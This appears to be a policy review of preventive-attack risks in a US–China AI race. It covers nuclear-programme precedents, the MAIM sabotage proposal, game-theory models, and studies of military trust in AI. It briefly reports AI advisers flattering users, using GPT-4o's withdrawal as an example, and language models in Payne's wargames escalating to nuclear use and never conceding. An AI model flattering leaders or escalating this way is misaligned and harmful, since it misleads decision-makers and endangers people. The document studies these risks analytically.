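Chinese leaders do not currently seem to hold the most dangerous beliefs. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that most reports suggest Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI policy the way it guides Silicon Valley. If the Chinese government planned to copy American advances, it would also have reason to steal American research rather than destroy it.

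Like Lalwani, Mueller advises the state that is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. The US government has limited control over such exaggeration, because AI companies attract investment by making large claims.

### What happened to nuclear programmes

The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, compiles data on cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had fought the other state before, if the other state was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests.

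All three conditions applied to the United States and China in the early 1960s. In 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow ask whether the Soviet Union would help stop China from getting the bomb, or accept American action to stop it. Khrushchev was not interested. A 1964 State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify an unprovoked attack. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

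American intelligence would have been a poor basis for an attack. Analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so a raid on the suspected plutonium plant might not have prevented the test. Kennedy was also much more alarmed by the prospect of a Chinese bomb than the officials who wrote the 1964 study. They had similar evidence about the programme but disagreed about what China could do with a bomb.

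The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1969, after fighting Chinese troops on their shared border. That August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. China already had some nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007, and neither attack led to a war. But an attack can strengthen the target's determination. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme before the 1981 raid and secretly began one in response.

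The attacks on Iran that began in June 2025 were much larger. Israel bombed nuclear and military sites and killed nuclear scientists, and on 22 June the United States struck three nuclear sites, including the underground plant at Fordow. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire on 24 June. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites. In an early assessment, American intelligence analysts estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. In the months after the strikes, international inspectors could not verify what had happened to Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, about 440 kilograms before the war. By March 2026 the United States and Iran were fighting again.

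These cases show that governments do sometimes attack to stop a technology, even when they expect only to delay it. They are much weaker evidence of whether the United States and China would attack each other, because none of the countries bombed had nuclear weapons. When the target already had them, as China did in 1969, the state threatening it did not attack.

### Why AI is a harder target

The United States needed to hit only three sites when it attacked Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025. An attack on a rival's AI programme could involve many more targets, including data centres, laboratories, chip factories, power supplies, the models and the people who build them. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

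Destroying only some of a rival's data centres might not delay it for long. Suppose a rival has 300 equally large data centres and an attack destroys 100 of them. If the rival can keep doubling its computing power every year, it will be back where it started in about seven months. Its models would also survive if it had kept copies elsewhere. An attacker could slow the rival for longer by destroying factories that make advanced chips, since there are few of them. But many of the best are in Taiwan and supply companies around the world.

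Most AI data centres also belong to companies and serve ordinary customers. An attack might cut off services to hospitals, banks and foreign firms, which would make it harder to present as a limited military strike. But a state already at war may attack commercial data centres anyway, as Iran did in March 2026 when it bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Nothing suggests that Iran was trying to prevent an American lead in AI.

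The hardest problem may be deciding when to attack. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium and compare that with roughly the level a bomb requires. AI has no equivalent measure, because a model may be excellent at mathematics and poor at planning, and its owner may keep its best version secret. A state that attacks too early might stop something harmless, but if it waits too long it would fail to prevent the lead.

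In a CNAS report, Jacob Stokes recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. His options include military strikes on data centres, possibly before China has finished the system. William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, called it the height of recklessness to strike data centres because of what China might later do with them. Stokes also wants officials to consider the risk of a general war, and an exercise could persuade them not to attack. But if Beijing learned of the planning, it could see it as evidence that the United States intended to strike.

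### Could threats of sabotage keep the peace?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that the danger of attack could restrain the race. They propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, which they compare to nuclear deterrence. If one state tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at most important tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could first secretly disrupt the training of a model and, if that failed, destroy the data centres. Knowing this, no state would try to get superintelligence alone.

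The proposal is partly a forecast. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, it predicts that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival is about to build superintelligence alone, and will therefore use force to prevent it. The proposal also describes the obvious alternative, a crash programme to win the race, as unreliable. Hendrycks, who co-wrote it, told Lawfare that the United States could not assume it would have a substantial lead.

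Writing for RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr later restated their main objections, which are that neither side could destroy enough targets, that intelligence about the other's progress would rarely be good enough to justify an attack, and that there is no obvious point at which to launch one. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could also use it to block the attack. Each side would therefore study the other's AI programme with growing suspicion, ready to attack on ambiguous evidence.

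The objection about the number of targets is strongest against a plan to destroy a whole country's AI industry. Sabotaging a single training run would involve far fewer targets, and a state might do it without admitting responsibility. But smaller sabotage gives the other side less reason to give up, since it could restart the run with better security. The missing threshold is a more serious problem, because deterrence works best when a state knows what it must not do.

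The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also misleading. Mazarr points out that peace in the Cold War rested on second-strike capability, which left neither side with a reason to strike first. Under MAIM, peace depends on each side being ready to strike first. Putting missiles in well-protected silos makes a first strike less attractive, but protecting data centres that well would undermine MAIM, because a rival could no longer stop a bid for superintelligence.

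Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have since responded to their critics. Mazarr remains unconvinced and proposes an alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, improve their intelligence on each other's progress, keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and make their societies better able to withstand attacks and accidents. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so there would be no single moment when an attack looked necessary.

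Mazarr's strategy is safer than MAIM if he is right that AI will progress gradually. If AI research sped up suddenly, a promise not to attack would become harder to keep just when it mattered most. He argues that resilience would still help, because a state that could survive the shock would have less reason to strike.

### Is speed or delay more dangerous?

In their chapters of the 2025 collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, disagree about how the pace of AI affects the risk of war. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other. Faster progress towards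 AGI would shorten that period, provided that governments could see how their rivals were doing. They would need some evidence, such as test results and the amount of computing power used, but companies would not have to publish their models.

Brundage thinks speed is the problem. The Cold War rivals had years to work out ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to set up channels to communicate. But AI could change the strategic situation in weeks or months, so a government might think it had very little time to act. He warns that a state might feel compelled to strike on incomplete information if it believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. He calls this preemptive war, although it would be preventive.

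He also argues that competition makes companies careless. By 2025, AI developers usually gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks to examine new models, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. Some of the change may reflect better testing methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

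Kreps and Brundage also expect different timetables. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so on her timetable even a faster race might take a decade. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

Suppose an ambiguous period of 20 years carries a 1 per cent risk of preventive attack each year, or about 18 per cent in total. Shortening the period to three years would reduce the total risk only if the yearly risk stayed below about 6.5 per cent, and whether it would is a guess. Powell's work on power shifts gives some reason to agree with Brundage, because a rising state has less time to make concessions when power shifts quickly. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, and racing states have more reason to keep secrets. She acknowledges that a state could put itself at a disadvantage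 by opening up when its rival does not.

### The race as a game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a simple model to show when two countries would race even though both would prefer not to. Each chooses between steady development and an accelerated programme that neglects safety. The first to get AGI receives A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the steady country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as accidents, misuse and conflict between great powers.

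The last two columns use invented values, with A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25.

| Choices | Expected payoff | With c = 1 | With c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both develop steadily | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| One accelerates: payoff to that country | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7 | 5 |
| One accelerates: payoff to the steady country | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 3 |

When c is 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. Both therefore accelerate and get 5, although they could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever

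(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by racing against a steady rival, which is 2 in this example. When c is 3, a country no longer benefits from racing against a steady rival, but it still benefits from racing against one that accelerates. Each country should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to hold back.

In this game, better information about the rival can prevent a race only if leaders think the dangers of racing outweigh its rewards. If they think the rewards are greater, each will race even when certain the other won't.

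Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them develops AGI. Each can then threaten to race forever if the other races. Suppose c is 1 and that, in each year without AGI, each country earns 1 if both are steady and 0.5 if both race, while a country racing alone earns 1.5. The threat keeps both steady as long as the chance of AGI arriving each year is below 50 per cent. Above that, AGI is likely to arrive too soon for the threat of a long race to deter much, so restraint is easier to arrange while AGI still looks distant.

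Neither version of the game lets a country attack. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds the option of sabotage. Cooperation between the United States and China would produce the most economic growth, but in the one-round game the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the chance of a preemptive strike strengthens the incentives to compete. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repetition can support cooperation, so its effect depends on a model's other assumptions. In both models, shared dangers such as misuse or loss of control could give rivals a reason to cooperate.

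The payoffs in such games are assumptions, so the models cannot show how likely an attack is. They also treat each country as one decision-maker, although private companies do most of the work on AI and their goals may differ from their governments' goals.

### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Mueller describes three ways to discourage a preventive attack, each of which changes one term of the condition at the start of this section. Protection lowers r by making an attack less likely to stop the project. Threats of retaliation raise K. Reassurance lowers L by making a rival's lead look less harmful.

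A state can protect its AI by hiding or hardening its facilities, defending them, or spreading the work across more sites. It has to pay for these measures in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. Private companies may also resist measures that slow them down. Even good protection may not deter sabotage if the attacker would lose little by failing. A state might then find a hacking campaign worthwhile even with a 5 per cent chance of success.

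Threats of retaliation cost less up front, but they deter only an attacker who believes them. A nuclear threat is credible against a massive bombardment but not against a computer virus. Threatening to retaliate in kind may not work either, since a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI industry if the leader lost its industry too. Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked. The United States would quickly identify a country that launched missiles at its data centres, but might need months to trace a mysterious software failure, if it could trace it at all.

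Reassurance could include sharing technology or giving rivals a stake in the benefits. Mueller thinks it would be hard to persuade Beijing to welcome an American monopoly on AGI, but other countries might be easier to convince. Rewards work best if they continue for as long as the other side behaves well, because a one-time reward gives it no reason to keep its word afterward.

The three approaches can conflict. A state that leaves its data centres exposed to reassure a rival cannot also protect them fully. Disclosing where they are and how they work may calm suspicion, but it also gives an attacker better information. The forces needed to retaliate can look like preparations for a first strike. Mueller favours measures that avoid these conflicts, such as spare capacity and a better ability to trace attacks, which give a state little power to hurt others.

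*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) gives priority to avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI weapons, without trying to slow progress or win the race. A country that expected to survive in second place would have less reason to attack the leader. However, these countermeasures may themselves look threatening.

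Brundage wants the United States and China to agree on minimum protection for the most capable AI systems, so that terrorists and smaller states cannot steal them. But if China could no longer obtain American advances by spying, it might fall further behind and feel more pressure to attack. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first, which would be far less dangerous than bombing the data centres. Theft could keep a lead short, but it would also spread a dangerous technology.

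Limits on AI development would need verification. Brundage thinks hardware could offer a way to do this, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and large data centres use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could estimate how much computing power a country has, but they would find it harder to establish who controls it and what it is used for. A country might rent a data centre abroad, and better algorithms could let it do more with the same chips. Chips with built-in guarantees might eventually solve some of these problems.

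The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. CNAS notes that their leaders discussed it in Beijing in May 2026 and told officials to set up a channel for further talks. After their September summit, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). China's statement called the latter the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, September 2026). The next exchange is due by November. A channel for incidents falls well short of the promise not to attack that Mazarr wants, but it could help if a large data centre failed and its owner had to decide within hours whether the cause was sabotage or a fault.

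## Could AI make leaders misjudge a war?

AI advice could make a leader overrate the chances of winning a war. Experiments with military personnel give little support to the best-known explanation of how this might happen, which is blind trust in AI. A greater danger may be that no government knows how its own AI would perform against another great power's. AI could also make war less likely by bringing two rivals' estimates of their strength closer together, but only if both believed the AI.

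### How advice could go wrong

Governments already use AI for some of this work. *Computer says, “war”?* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) reports that contractors have tested systems for predicting an adversary's attacks. In late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each agreed to supply models to American government agencies through defence companies. Erskine and Miller expect AI to influence decisions to go to war in two ways. Automated defences might start the fighting themselves, or advisory systems might give predictions and recommendations to leaders who still make the decision.

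An advisory system may be wrong. A language model produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, so a false statement can sound as fluent as a true one. Its training data may also be a poor match for the next war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives the example of data from counterinsurgency in Iraq and Afghanistan. An officer would probably notice an invented air base but might miss a bad assumption about how long the enemy's ammunition would last.

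An AI system may also tell leaders what they want to hear. Brundage, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that AI systems readily pander to human biases. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users too much.

Suppose a leader thinks his country has an even chance of winning a war. If an AI system that is right 80 per cent of the time predicts victory, he should raise his estimate to 80 per cent. But if the system tends to give users the answers they want, it might predict victory 90 per cent of the time when his country would win and 80 per cent of the time when it would lose. Its prediction should then raise his estimate only to 53 per cent.

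If both leaders mistake a flattering AI system for an honest one, each will estimate his own chance of winning at 0.8, and the two estimates will exceed 1 by 0.6. If each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, any excess above 0.2 rules out a deal. If both leaders allowed for the flattery, the excess would be only 0.06, and a deal would still be possible.

AI could also leave leaders less time to check the advice. AI Frontiers argues that hypersonic weapons, which use AI to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut the time leaders have to respond to a nuclear attack from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and later dropped them. This problem matters most when a government thinks it is under attack, because a government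 planning an invasion usually has months to question its forecasts.

### Do soldiers trust the machine?

People can rely too much on automated advice (automation bias) or reject it even when it is better than their own judgement (algorithm aversion). Both errors can be deadly. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft after the system had classified them as missiles. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian but that the crew rejected that identification.

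The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that legal and ethical scholars often assume that people will defer to AI when choosing targets, and overlook algorithm aversion, the reluctance to trust algorithms. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest experimental study of this aversion in military personnel, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli personnel that used a replica of a real AI targeting system. Participants were reluctant to trust the AI, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. When the system explained its recommendations, they were less averse and evaluated them more thoughtfully.

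A reader who commented on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) objected that people may behave more carefully when they know researchers are watching. The reader pointed to reports that Israeli operators approved targets from an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports about Lavender were probably wrong, and that its use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

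In an experiment in May 2025, Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were similar in age and education. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's. The researchers suspect that military education and training with AI helped, but they cannot prove it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and a survey of about 12 minutes cannot reproduce the pressure of battle.

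Political leaders may have had less training than the cadets. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an earlier experiment with 9,000 adults. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, while those with a little knowledge were prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. If leaders are similar, those who have had a few briefings on AI are the most likely to trust it too much.

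An AI system's good record can also make people careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. A government whose AI had chosen thousands of targets well might therefore trust its advice on the very different question of whether to start a war.

These experiments measure deference to AI in decisions about individual targets, so they are only indirect evidence of how leaders would judge a whole war. The case that flattery or haste would mislead a head of government rests on how AI models behave and on past crises, not on experiments with officials. Erskine and Miller add that leaders who mistake a model's fluent answers for reasoned judgement may defer to it more, and may use it to avoid responsibility for going to war.

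### An advantage nobody has tested

Leaders could misjudge a war even if they never asked AI for advice, because they would still have to estimate how well each side's military AI would work. Spies can count ships and missiles, but Kreps notes that progress in AI depends on data, private code and computing clusters, which outsiders find hard to assess.

Each government knows much more about its own systems than about its rival's. It can test them against a simulated enemy, but the simulation will leave out whatever the enemy has kept secret. Two rival armies could therefore both get excellent results, even though they cannot both win the war. The United States and China could not learn from the 2026 war with Iran how their systems would perform against each other, because Iran is not a great power. AI Frontiers says the first direct clash between advanced military AI systems will probably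 happen in a real crisis or war, so leaders will have no earlier case to learn from.

Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings warns that wars often begin when an attacker believes new technology will bring a quick and fairly easy victory. He thinks AI could encourage this belief because it can speed up war and attacks on command systems, so a government might hope to remove the enemy's leaders at the start. His examples include Germany's faith in its railways and industry in 1914 and the Bush administration's faith in precision weapons in Iraq in 2003.

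O'Hanlon's examples show that long wars have often begun with hopes of a quick victory. But he doesn't count states that gained a new technology and did not attack, such as the United States during its nuclear monopoly, so we can't tell from his examples how often a new technology leads to an attack. He also accepts that some wars are won quickly.

By contrast, Fearon argues, as described earlier, that fear of hidden hacking makes complicated attacks look riskier. A commander may not even be able to tell whether the enemy or his own side caused a failure in an exercise.

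Suppose each side thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning a war if its networks are secure and a 0.3 chance if the enemy has penetrated them. Suppose also that each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of what is in dispute by fighting, so a deal is possible only if their estimates add up to 1.2 or less. If both sides are sure their networks are secure, their estimates add up to 1.4, which is too high for a deal. If each side thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the enemy is inside its networks, both estimates fall to 0.58 and add up to 1.16, so a deal is possible.

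This only works if neither side knows it has the advantage. If one side has secretly broken into the other's networks and raises its estimate to 0.8, the total rises to 1.38, because the victim doesn't know to lower its own.

### When language models play the leaders

Researchers have also put language models in the role of leaders. In an early example, Rivera and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, but AI has advanced a great deal since then.

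Lamparth and colleagues' *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or just state what a team would do. The models also failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds, which matters because the course of a real crisis depends on who is in charge.

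In the best-known study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. They chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. The options had numerical values that the models could not see. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Otherwise the game ended after 40 turns or at an earlier deadline. Any nuclear-level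 action carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that made it more extreme.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, or 20 out of 21. He sets the threshold at a value of 450, but some options above it are only threats:

| Option | Value | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening the opponent's forces with nuclear weapons | 350 | No |
| A tactical nuclear strike on a military target | 450 | Yes |
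| Several tactical nuclear strikes | 725 | Yes |
| Threatening major cities | 850 | Yes, although it is a threat |
| A final warning before an all-out strike | 950 | Yes, although it is a threat |
| A nuclear attack on the capital and population centres | 1,000 | Yes |

The 95 per cent figure may therefore overstate how often the models fired a nuclear weapon. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents turned two less extreme choices by GPT-5.2 into all-out attacks. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

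The game's rules encouraged escalation. Threats against cities gained much less territory before either side had used a nuclear weapon, so the models had a reason to use one. In one scenario, they were told that survival required "decisive nuclear action". Combat wore down their forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. Leaving out those deaths is like making the cost of war very small in the bargaining model. But the rules do not fully explain the models' behaviour, because when GPT-5.2 played itself in one scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

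Deadlines also changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. It was usually restrained in its four open-ended games against other models and lost them all, but it escalated much further in its eight games with deadlines and won six. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario. Still, a government that tested an AI adviser only in calm conditions could misjudge what the adviser would recommend in a crisis.

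AI Frontiers argues that such studies miss how states decide. It says the 2024 American–Chinese agreement on human control of nuclear weapons was easy to reach because leaders do not want to give up the most important decision of their lives. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces found none that sought AI to make nuclear decisions. Payne agrees that nobody proposes to let language models decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and says 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

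AI Frontiers also doubts that leaders would follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. This is reassuring if a model recommends a nuclear strike to a cautious president, but much less so if it tells an ambitious leader that he is right.

### Could better estimates prevent a war?

AI might also correct leaders' mistakes. The NATO officials in the survey described earlier were badly overconfident, and a system with more accurate probabilities could show leaders that their plans were riskier than they thought. Kreps hopes advanced AI could help rivals foresee the consequences of their actions, such as the economic damage from sanctions or the domestic effects of a blockade.

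In the bargaining model, however, peace requires the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning to be compatible, but not necessarily accurate. Suppose A's true chance of winning is 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting.

| Who believes the AI's estimate? | A's estimate of its chances | B's estimate of its chances | Total | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | No |
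| Only A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | No |
| Both sides | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Both sides, but the AI is wrong | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | Yes |

If only state A believes the AI's estimate, A becomes more realistic, but the two states still cannot agree. If both believe a wrong estimate, they can avoid war, although state B will concede more than it needs to.

Better intelligence on one side can make war more likely. Suppose each side first thinks it has a 0.5 chance of winning, and A then uses AI to work out, correctly, that its chance is 0.75. If B doesn't know this, the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to 1.25 and a deal is no longer possible.

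A could tell B what its AI had found, but B might suspect a bluff, and showing B the evidence could reveal A's war plans or the weaknesses A had found in B's defences.

Kreps proposes that governments and companies build separate simulation systems with common rules for their assumptions, tests and results. Rivals could then compare forecasts without sharing their models. She thinks AI's tendency to make content more alike, which people criticise in the arts, would help here because it could give rivals similar expectations. But she accepts that a state might keep information secret to gain an advantage, and that shared systems could spread errors if governments treated their results as neutral truth.

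Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether such forecasts were good, because there is no real test data for a war between the United States and China. Governments could check a system's predictions of frequent events, such as military exercises, but success there would be weak evidence that it could predict a great-power war. Payne's games suggest why, since the models' forecasts of their rivals' next moves were often close but sometimes failed when it mattered most. In one game, Claude was well ahead with one turn left before the deadline and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out nuclear attack and won.

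Even a forecast that both sides trusted could be dangerous if it showed that one of them would soon be much weaker. *Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that uncertainty about such shifts in power prevents some wars, and the forecast would remove that uncertainty.
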